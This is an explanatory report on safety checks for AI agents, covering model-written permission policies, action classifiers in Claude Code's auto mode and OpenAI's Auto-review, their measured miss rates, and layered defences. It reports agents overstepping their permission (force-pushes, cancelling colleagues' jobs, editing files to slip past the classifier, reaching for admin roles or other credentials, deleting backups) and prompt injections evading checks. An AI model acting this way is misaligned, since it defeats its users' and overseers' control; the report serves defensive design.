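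The method depends on how precisely a model can read a request. In tests, three open-weight models identified the kind of action in 73 to 85 per cent of cases but the exact records in only 18 to 58 per cent. When Zhu and Wang ran the whole system on 198 trials with an attack or an unclear request, it accepted 40 unsafe drafts and carried out none of them. However, it also completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review, which makes the first result less impressive. Of those 108, 36 produced a draft for a person to approve, and most of the others failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang later applied a stricter check to the recorded runs, which would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but cut the useful ones from 36 to 15.

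Coarser permissions are easier to get right. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and choose from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. On tasks from an invented company, limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9 per cent of access, weighted by risk. Adding the model's choice for each task raised this to 84.4 per cent. Both figures count the removal of access the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. In 21 per cent of the test tasks, the model withheld at least one necessary permission. The model also relies on the task description being genuine, so it will grant too much access if an attacker has altered the description.

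### How often is the generated policy wrong?

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), most systems that turn ordinary language into formal rules leave the translation to a single model call that nobody checks. A mistake in that call affects the whole task, so the policy generator may be a single point of failure.

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how accurately models turn IT help desk requests into exact changes to an access policy. The worst model got 24.2 per cent right and the best 96.9 per cent. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, and only the most capable could reliably handle requests phrased in abstract terms. Together with Zhu and Wang's results, this suggests that models are much better at recognizing what kind of action a user wants than at writing down its exact limits.

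The same model can also write different policies from the same text. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a model translated an airline's written rules into code ten times, five in each of two set-ups. Only three of the ten translations matched a reference policy's perfect score on three new tasks. Testing against old records didn't reliably find the faults. One sample of recorded decisions contained no cancellation that the correct rule would allow, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have given the same answers. A policy written for a single task is even harder to test because it has no past decisions to check against.

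*Environment Steering* (2026) describes a model that was given a request to summarize a patient's recent visit. The model wrote rules that the agent's answer must be checked against a blacklist and must not refer to other patients. The user hadn't asked for either rule, so a model can supply some ordinary professional norms by itself. The researchers checked the generated policies by hand but warn that some may still be too strict, too loose or missing.

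### The three clinic pairs

Generated policies work best on Pair C. When the user asks which folders could go, the model should write a policy that lets the agent list folders but not delete them. When the user orders the 2019 folder deleted, the policy should let the agent delete only that folder. The model also interprets the user's request, which the purpose attribute in Cedar left to somebody else.

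In Pair A, the outcome depends on how the user describes the recipient. If the user asks the agent to send the result to the patient's doctor, a Sapien policy can require the agent to look up the patient's record and email only a physician named there. That allows the email if K. Lee is the physician and blocks it if K. Lee is the employer. But if the user writes "send it to K. Lee", the generator has only a name, and the policy will probably allow the email in both cases.

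Generated policies do worst on Pair B, where the user's request is worded identically in both cases. Sapien's generator receives the same text both times, so nothing in its input would lead to different policies. Conseca's developer could add the machine's identity to the trusted context, and the model might then forbid the deletion on the live system. But a static rule could use the same fact without a model.

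| Pair | The clinic's Cedar rules | Generated policy |
|---|---|---|
| A. Recipient | Separate the cases | Separates them if the request describes the recipient's role |
| B. Environment | Separate the cases | Does not, unless the trusted context identifies the machine |
| C. Request | Do not separate them | Separates the cases |

The clinic could use both and run a call only if both allow it:

allowed(call) = static(call) ∧ generated(call)

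Zhu and Wang's certificates work this way, and Progent also lets an organization set fixed prohibitions that no generated policy can override. With both policies, the clinic could separate the cases in all three pairs. The Cedar rule would also stop the deletion in Pair C when the user is wrong about the archive, because it blocks deleting a live folder without a current backup. The disadvantage is that the agent can't make a call if either policy wrongly blocks it.

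### Vague, mistaken and harmful requests

A vague request like "tidy the patient records" leads to a vague policy. For "handle my inbox", the policy has to allow almost any action on email. Tiffany and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to reply to Bob when the inbox contains emails from two Bobs. Sapien allows a reply to either, including one who is an attacker. The researchers suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user what they meant before writing the policy.

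Sapien also doesn't check whether a clear request is appropriate, so it would let a staff member delete the 2019 folder instead of the 2009 one, or email a test result to the patient's employer. The generator can't determine from the request alone whether an action needs confirmation, since that depends on whether the action can be undone and how much risk the user accepts. Tiffany and colleagues leave such cases to other safeguards, including a separate step in which the user confirms the action.

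The tools also limit how tight a policy can be. A tool that runs any Python program is harder to restrict than one that deletes a named folder, because the folder's name is an argument the enforcer can check, whereas it would have to work out what the program does. In their Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues turned off a tool of this kind for every agent and made Sapien's policies restrict which terminal commands could run.

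## How well do models judge whether an action is safe to run?

Unlike a policy generator, an action classifier has to judge each call that might do harm. It can take earlier actions into account, but it has many more chances to be wrong.

The best-documented classifier is in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic released auto mode as an option in March 2026, after finding that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. It became the default for most subscribers in August, and the *Permission modes* page of Claude Code's documentation now lists it as the default on every plan.

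### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, and the classifier checks only the third. The first tier contains tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, and commands the user has approved in advance. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which run unchecked because a programmer can review and undo them with version control. The third contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

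The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the material and outputs a single yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if it passes this filter. Otherwise, the same model rereads the material and reasons step by step before making the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower, more expensive second stage runs only occasionally.

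Both stages use a prompt with more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a description of which systems belong to the user. The model checks the action against the rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. It has to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the model evaluates the script. Anything the agent chose counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the job might have been someone else's.

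A blocked agent can try something else, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, because an agent that has decided to delete something can argue convincingly for it, for example by claiming that the user "implicitly approved" the deletion earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

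Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when engineers added the agent's messages and the tool results to its input, although an ideal judge could only gain from the extra material. The engineers suggest that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. They published no figures for this comparison and reported one result for both additions, so it isn't clear which made the classifier worse. Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 incident had a similar result. Its monitor flagged far more actions once researchers removed the agent's reasoning.

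The engineers also tried removing the user's messages. With only the tool calls, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, a classifier can't always check the basis for an agent's action. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. At the clinic, such a classifier could separate the cases in Pair C, where the user's words differ. It would struggle with Pair A if K. Lee's role appeared only in the address book, because it wouldn't see the result of that lookup. In Pair B, it would treat both deletions alike unless its input specified which machine was live.

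### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work, on 52 real overeager actions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release actions but can't block any that the filter let through. Adding it could therefore only reduce false positives and increase misses. It released about 95 per cent of the harmless actions it received and about 11 per cent of the overeager ones, which shows that it does distinguish between them.

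The 17 per cent figure is the most important of these and the least certain. It represents about nine actions out of 52, and with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also find harder to detect.

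### When dangerous actions are rare

How often a block is correct depends on the share of actions that are dangerous, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | about 8 | about 40 |
| Allowed | about 2 | about 9,950 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

The classifier blocks about 48 of the 10,000 actions, and eight of those blocks, or one in six, are correct. The same classifier would be right in about two of every three blocks if 100 of the actions were dangerous, and in about one of every 50 if only one were.

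The classifier is worth keeping even though a low share of its blocks are correct. Using the losses from the deletion example, 1 for a wrong block and 100 for a harmful action that runs, allowing all 10,000 actions would lose 1,000. The fast filter alone would lose about 915, nearly all of it from wrong blocks, and the two stages together would lose about 210. The filter alone would be better than both stages only if a harmful action were more than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block, which is conceivable for an agent working on a hospital's live records.

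Base rates also make it hard to interpret reports from customers. In August, Anthropic cited the payroll company Gusto, where about 10 per cent of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode was effective. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. The number of blocks alone can't show whether the classifier stopped anything dangerous.

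### Seeing the danger but misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier correctly detected that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

In one of the engineers' examples, the user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Force-pushing is one way to tidy a pull request, but the user did not mention it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as permission for the next one. The engineers tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The model that judged Zhang and colleagues' AuthorizationBench runs could also interpret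 consent too broadly.

The classifier has to accept some implied consent, as the law of agency does, but the current documentation sets a stricter test for actions on the blocked list. The user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. By this test, the clinic employee who wrote "delete the 2019 folder" has consented to that deletion, but "clear out the old records" would be too vague to count as consent.

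Prohibitions take effect more easily. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes that its rules would otherwise allow. But it rereads the prohibition from the conversation at each check, so the prohibition is lost if compaction removes that message, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

### Are people any better?

In March, Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement on running without checks but arguably a step back from careful manual approval. By August, the company was arguing that most manual approval isn't careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

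That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse, but they may do so because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous. Their settings are more revealing, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

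Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

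The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people at different points, but approval fatigue would produce the same pattern.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own files were at risk might well refuse more often. The testers probably also missed the dangerous command more often because it was rare. In Yan's experiment, where overreaching actions were far more common, people who decided on every action blocked most of the overreaching ones. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the testers or for auto mode in this study, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Still, the gap is so large that these limitations are unlikely to account for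 all of it. Auto mode very probably catches a larger share of blatantly dangerous commands than someone clicking through dozens of prompts.

The other August evidence comes from several sources, all of them working with Anthropic or for it.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | Research vendor hired by Anthropic | Testers caught 13.6%, auto mode 89% |
| Real sessions flagged for review | Anthropic, using a model as the grader | Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manual ones |
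| Artificial attacks added to real coding runs | Apollo Research, in a two-week pilot | Miss rate of 12%, then 7% after Anthropic made changes |
| Prompt injections | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | None of 720 attempts succeeded |

The session comparison is the only one based on ordinary work, but it is also the easiest to misread because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people and the classifier are equally good at preventing it.

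Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the company's safety system flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions. Serious harm found in flagged sessions would then affect 0.063 per cent of all manual sessions and 0.072 per cent of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are hypothetical, but nobody can rule out a reversal without the real ones.

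The prompt injection result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. With all permission checks off, attacks on the same generation of Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode most of the time.

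### Facts that Anthropic added later

After Apollo's first round of attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the revised classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the original had caught.

One of the new facts is whether a push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may expose company secrets, and the command may not show whether the repository is public or private. The clinic's Pair A is the same kind of case.

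The command "git reset --hard" permanently discards a folder's uncommitted work, meaning changes that version control hasn't yet saved, but does little harm if there is none. Claude Code now runs a status check itself before a command of this kind and passes the result to the classifier.

These additions are consistent with the earlier finding that more context lowered accuracy, because the engineers had originally tried adding everything the agent wrote and read. Now the harness looks up one relevant fact and passes the classifier a short answer, so the agent has no chance to argue and there is little room for planted instructions. Developers can supply further facts in the same way. The classifier also now receives the project's standing instructions, which Claude Code reads from a file called CLAUDE.md. This larger addition is safe only if outsiders can't edit the file.

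### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally runs inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and keeps it off the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, it asks the user for approval. With Auto-review, a second agent answers the request in the user's place.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found another route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

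The two companies give their judges different information. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. It therefore has evidence that Claude Code's classifier lacks, such as a list showing who owns a job, but an attacker has more ways to reach the reviewer.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3 per cent of artificial overeager actions. This can't be compared with the 83 per cent that Anthropic's auto mode caught in March, because Anthropic used real incidents. Auto-review also denied 99.3 per cent of prompt injections in three categories, including attempts to steal secrets, but 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that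 researchers often agreed.

OpenAI measured usability by the share of user-approved requests that Auto-review also approved, which was 99.1 per cent. User approval is a poor standard of correctness because some users approve commands without understanding them, which Trębacz and colleagues list as a reason for building the feature. Auto-review may therefore have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with users.

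They report that people and automated tools trying to break the system misled it into approving commands the user had not consented to. The system also doesn't review anything that happens inside the sandbox, so a model with a hidden goal could do damage there or make a request that looks innocent.

### Independent tests on unclear requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much higher miss rates. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old jobs, deleting stored files or restarting a service. Each environment contained things the agent was allowed to change and very similar things it was not, such as a colleague's jobs. Some requests named the target, while others only described it, for example as "the stale jobs".

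The agent attempted 142 changes outside its permitted scope, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81 per cent. In 51 of those cases, the classifier had no chance to intervene because the agent edited project files directly, which auto mode allows as a second-tier action. The test environments kept their lists of jobs and files in ordinary project files, and the agent edited these lists when it couldn't find the proper command. Version control could restore an edited list but might not undo whatever the edit had triggered.

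The missing commands made such edits more common, but the classifier also did badly on the actions it received. It missed 64 of the 91 out-of-scope actions (70.3 per cent) and blocked 22 of the 69 allowed ones (31.9 per cent). Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, along with the Chinese agent Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). They recorded every action each agent submitted to its checker, then resubmitted them, first with the original request and then with one added sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change.

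| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved during the task | Approved on recheck | Approved on recheck with the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The share of authorized actions that were wrongly blocked also fell, from between 10 and 42 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent. A checker that had only become more cautious would have blocked more authorized and unauthorized actions alike.

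Results improved because most of the original errors came from missing information rather than poor judgment. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a human reviewer with the same information couldn't have known the rule either. For example, the benchmark lets the agent cancel only the user's own jobs even when the request omits the word "my". Yang and colleagues' count shows that the answer key often enforces limits the prompt doesn't state, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of the stated limits.

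A good human reviewer might still have noticed that the request was unclear and asked. The checkers showed little sign of such caution. When the user hadn't stated the boundary, a block was almost no evidence that an action had crossed it. During the original tasks, Claude Code's checker blocked 46 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and 37 per cent of the authorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and the other two checkers did no better.

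### Would a better model or more context help?

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and recognizing what the user wanted. But when Yang and colleagues gave each checker's recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

For Claude Code they fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer whenever it reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. For the same reason, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorized actions.

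These two findings can both be true, because a stronger model can interpret a clear request better but still can't recover a rule that nobody wrote down.

Yang and colleagues tested nine models in ten settings with the same procedure, varying the context the models received.

| What the model received | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
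| Also the tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Also each target's owner, status and other properties | 59% | 1% |

To judge whether an agent may cancel a job, a model needs to know who owns the job and whether the agent may cancel colleagues' jobs. Being told the owner's name matters most when a command contains only a job number. When models were told which jobs the agent could cancel but weren't shown tool outputs, they missed 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations. Adding the outputs cut that to 4 per cent. So Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results makes models miss more wrong cancellations when users give precise instructions, although this test did not include attackers who plant text in those results.

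*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents themselves on 135 pairs of situations much like the clinic's. In each pair, the agent should carry out a request in one case and refuse the same request in the other, because one fact about its source or authority differs. When ten leading models weren't told who was authorized to do what, they got both cases right in only 5.8 per cent of pairs and carried out both requests in 55 per cent. Much of this failure is again due to a lack of evidence, and Siu and colleagues conclude that the harness should check authorization instead of leaving it to the model.

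Models still make some errors when they have all the information they need. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorization and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. In its explanations, it mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible. Approving them is reasonable if the reviewer is meant to prevent serious damage, but not if it is meant to keep the agent within what the user permitted.

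Stating the scope also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the checkers had none to catch. But the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Ordinary users would have to think of the limits themselves or wait for the agent to ask, and according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

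### Willison's objection

When auto mode launched, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objected to relying on AI to protect against prompt injection because its decisions are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different answers. Willison preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic itself recommended using the feature in isolated environments in its launch announcement, also titled *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and warned that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous or the model had too little information about its environment.

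In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them. An agent that retries a blocked action may therefore get it approved, which is one reason for the limit of three blocks in a row.

By August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison noted that it had missed 11 per cent of the planted commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Willison still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

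This preference is well founded for leaks and attacks. A sandbox with no network access stops an agent from sending files to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's instructions are. A sandbox is less useful against an overeager agent that must be able to change what it is working on. If the clinic's assistant can change the 2019 folder, the sandbox will allow the deletion in both cases of Pair C.

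## How can a model's judgment be used without everything depending on it?

A sandbox can't distinguish an order from a question, so in Pair C something still has to interpret the user's words. A model can do this, but it will sometimes be wrong. The harm from a wrong answer depends on what else limits the agent.

### The worst-answer test

A single point of failure is a component whose error alone can let serious harm through. To find one, a designer can suppose that each component in turn always gives the worst possible answer while the others work properly, and then work out what harm could get through. The test also assumes that the agent is attempting something harmful, because otherwise there would be no harm for the faulty component to let through.

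Suppose the clinic's assistant has an account with full rights, and that the clinic relies on a single check at a time.

| Component | Worst answer | What can then happen | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writer | A policy that allows every call | The agent can do anything its account can do, for the whole task | A fixed policy that every call must also satisfy |
| Action classifier | "Allow", every time | Every harmful call that reaches the classifier runs | Fixed rules that the enforcer applies before the classifier |
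| Human approver | "Yes" to every prompt | Every harmful call that reaches the person runs | Prohibitions that the person cannot waive |
| Enforcer | It runs calls without checking them | No policy has any effect | Credentials that the outside service itself restricts |
| Agent's credentials | They permit every operation | An agent that gets around the enforcer can do anything, as at PocketOS | Narrow credentials, and backups they cannot reach |

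Each safeguard in the last column works even if the component in its row is completely wrong. A second classifier might not meet that standard, because it might be wrong about the same calls as the first.

The test does not account for how likely the worst answer is. A classifier that misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands is much better than one that misses them all, and the clinic needs to know both how often the classifier errs and what happens when it does.

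### Generated policies move the risk

A generated policy replaces a classifier's many judgments with one. The model makes that judgment before the task starts, when no attacker's text is present and the user still has time to read the result. This is an improvement, but a mistake in the policy lasts for the whole task. If the policy wrongly allows deletions, the enforcer will allow them in every folder. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca's guarantees depend on the strength of its policies.

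Tiffany and colleagues applied something close to the worst-answer test to Sapien's yes-or-no checks during a task, but not to the model that writes the initial policy, which they assumed to be "properly trained and uncompromised". Sapien's results therefore include that model's ordinary mistakes but not its worst ones. If the model wrote a policy that allowed everything, Sapien would rule out almost no attacks.

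The assumption is reasonable for attackers, who cannot reach the policy writer, but less reasonable for misunderstandings, because the same model was both the agent and the policy writer in each run. A request that misled one could easily have misled the other.

### Let a model narrow permissions but never widen them

If the policy writer can only remove permissions that a fixed policy grants, like the model behind Zhu and Wang's certificates, it is no longer a single point of failure. At worst, it removes nothing, and the agent keeps the permissions in the fixed policy.

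Amazon's cloud service, AWS, supports this arrangement. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a program that takes on a role can supply an extra policy for the session. The session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role's policy and the extra one. A model could write the extra policy, and a mistake in it could not give the agent more permissions than the role allows.

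*Trident* (2026) describes an agent system whose security guarantees don't depend on any language model behaving correctly. In its example, a user's manager, Jane, has forwarded an email from a caterer, and the user asks the agent to do what the email requires and pay from the team account. An administrator has written a root policy for all office tasks. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved suppliers and lets the agent share files within the company. For this task, a model writes a tighter ceiling of one payment, plus replies to Jane and one supplier contact. It also writes the policy the agent starts with. Before the agent begins, a program checks that

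A(starting policy) ⊆ A(task ceiling) ⊆ A(root policy),

where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. If the model wrote the loosest ceiling this check would accept, a hijacked agent could make extra payments to approved suppliers or send the list of attendees to the whole company. It still could not pay a stranger.

The root policy has to cover every office task, so it can still allow considerable harm. The system also depends on the administrator who wrote the root policy and on the code that enforces it. But people can test both before any task begins, and an attacker's email can't change either. Trident's designers used a proof checker to verify the guarantees for a formal model of the enforcer, and separately verified selected parts of its code. The governing component in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) also has a formally verified core. These proofs don't show that the fixed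 policy is a good one. In one test attack on Trident, the agent visited a web page the attacker had chosen because the root policy allowed visits to any page during any task.

A system that narrows permissions also needs a rule for when the model gives no usable answer. If the certificate that Zhu and Wang use to restrict a task is missing, invalid or expired, their server refuses the call or asks for clarification. If it fell back on the account's full permissions instead, anyone who could make the model fail could remove the restriction. The same principle applies when one agent delegates work to another. In *MasDrift* (2026), the policy from the user's original request is passed along with the work, and each agent may keep or narrow it but never widen it.

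In Claude Code's auto mode, the reasoning stage can allow actions that the fast filter has flagged, so if it approved everything, the filter would block nothing. Requiring both stages to allow an action would stop more dangerous actions, but it would also stop every harmless action that the filter flags.

### Keep untrusted text away from the model that sets policy

Conseca's policy writer never reads untrusted text, so it has to predict what the agent will need. That is difficult in the caterer example, because the supplier's identity and the amount are in an email that an outsider wrote.

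Trident divides the work among three models. The first reads the email but has no tools. The second plans the agent's actions without seeing the email's text. The third writes the policy from the user's request, the root policy and the tool documentation. The second model can query the first for an answer from a fixed set, such as which of the three approved suppliers sent the email. Free text, including the amount, comes back as a sealed reference that the second model can pass to a tool but not read.

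The policy writer can also choose from templates that the administrator prepared. One permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account taken from a supplier's record. The enforcer fills in the account after the agent looks up the caterer. If someone has planted "our bank details have changed" in the email, a payment to the new account fails because that account came from the email, not the record. The attacker can still name a different approved supplier or raise the amount up to the limit, so the user might overpay a real supplier by thousands of dollars.

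The designers also limit how much the email can steer the planner. Each answer uses part of a budget measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit, and a choice among three suppliers uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58. With a total budget of B bits, an attacker can cause at most 2^B different sequences of visible actions, if everything else stays the same.

The limit is mathematically sound but loose. In the main benchmark, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for signals that a step had succeeded or failed. Even 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences, and a single bit can cause harm if the policy permits a harmful action. The experiments set the budgets too high to take effect, so the results below come from the sealed text, the policies and the approvals.

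In most of the benchmark's tasks, untrusted material determines part of what the agent should do. When the researchers approved every request, attacks succeeded in 3.4 to 4.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model. No attack succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call. The same tests included Progent, whose policy model reads tool results. When the researchers approved every update, 7.0 to 41.8 per cent of attacks against it succeeded.

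Trident's agents also completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4.1 and no attack, they completed 60.7 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for an agent with no defence. The researchers wrote the benchmark themselves and deliberately avoided the newest models, which resist many such attacks without an added defence. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the designs than about the risk to someone using a current agent.

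### Keep absolute prohibitions outside the model's discretion

The clinic may want to forbid its assistant from erasing backups or changing its own permissions, whatever a user asks. The enforcer can refuse these actions before consulting any model. In AWS, a policy that explicitly denies an operation overrides any policy that allows it (AWS, *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*). *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, likewise applies "hardline safety checks" before its ordinary rules.

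Prohibitions also protect people from being persuaded to approve harmful actions. In the caterer example, Trident rejects a payment to the planted account without asking the user, who might otherwise believe the email and approve the payment.

Rules that user consent cannot override also simplify the classifier's job. Auto mode's classifier often misread consent, but it doesn't have to interpret consent for an action that consent cannot authorize. Anthropic now has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets outside the organization. Auto mode should never approve these actions, even at the user's request. A user who wants to run such a command has to leave auto mode or run it by hand.

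A hard deny can still fail, because the classifier has to recognize that a command would send secrets somewhere. An ordinary permission rule takes effect before the classifier runs, so its prohibitions don't rely on the model. But these rules can only cover facts that software can establish exactly, such as a folder's name or a recipient's address.

A prohibition also blocks the action in the rare case where it would be right. If the caterer really has changed banks, an employee has to update the supplier's record before the agent can pay. A long list of prohibitions would create many such delays, so it makes sense to reserve prohibitions for actions that are rarely necessary and very harmful when wrong.

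### Give credentials only the power the task needs

All the rules so far depend on the enforcer. If it has a bug, or the agent gets around it, the agent can do anything its credentials allow. When the clinic's assistant starts a task, the harness could request temporary credentials that allow only the operations the task needs. The file service would then refuse an unneeded deletion even if the enforcer had allowed it.

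Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential nobody has issued, however well it reasons, so this protection should last as agents become more capable. The argument holds only if the agent can't find another credential, as the one at PocketOS did, or create one, as an agent with the right to manage accounts could. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control when asked to set up read-only access to billing. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a fixed rule against granting that role would have done the same without a model's judgment.

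Narrow credentials take work to set up, and some services don't offer them. If the credentials are too narrow, the task fails partway, which may leave the user with a half-finished change.

### Make actions reversible

Making actions reversible helps even when every judge is wrong. Software can take a snapshot, a copy of the system's state, before a risky change. With soft deletion, the system hides a folder immediately but erases it only after a set period. A delay works similarly for actions that have effects outside the system. For example, the clinic's mail program could hold each email for ten minutes so the sender can cancel it.

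Suppose the clinic keeps deleted folders for 30 days, staff notice nine out of ten harmful deletions within that time, and restoring a folder costs 5 units. The average loss from a harmful deletion is then

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5 units,

instead of 100. In the earlier example with 1,000 deletions, 20 of them harmful, allowing all of them would lose 290 units, compared with 980 for blocking them all. No component has to tell the harmful deletions from the harmless ones in advance, but somebody does have to notice them afterwards.

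The agent must not be able to delete the backups or use a route that the delay doesn't cover. Both happened at PocketOS.

Keeping deleted data also takes up storage and may conflict with a patient's request to erase a record. Being able to reverse an action doesn't help much with disclosures such as the one in Pair A.

### Send a few high-stakes cases to a person

Some actions are too important for a model to approve alone, but are legitimate too often for the clinic to prohibit them. Tiffany and colleagues leave these actions to a separate confirmation step, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for them.

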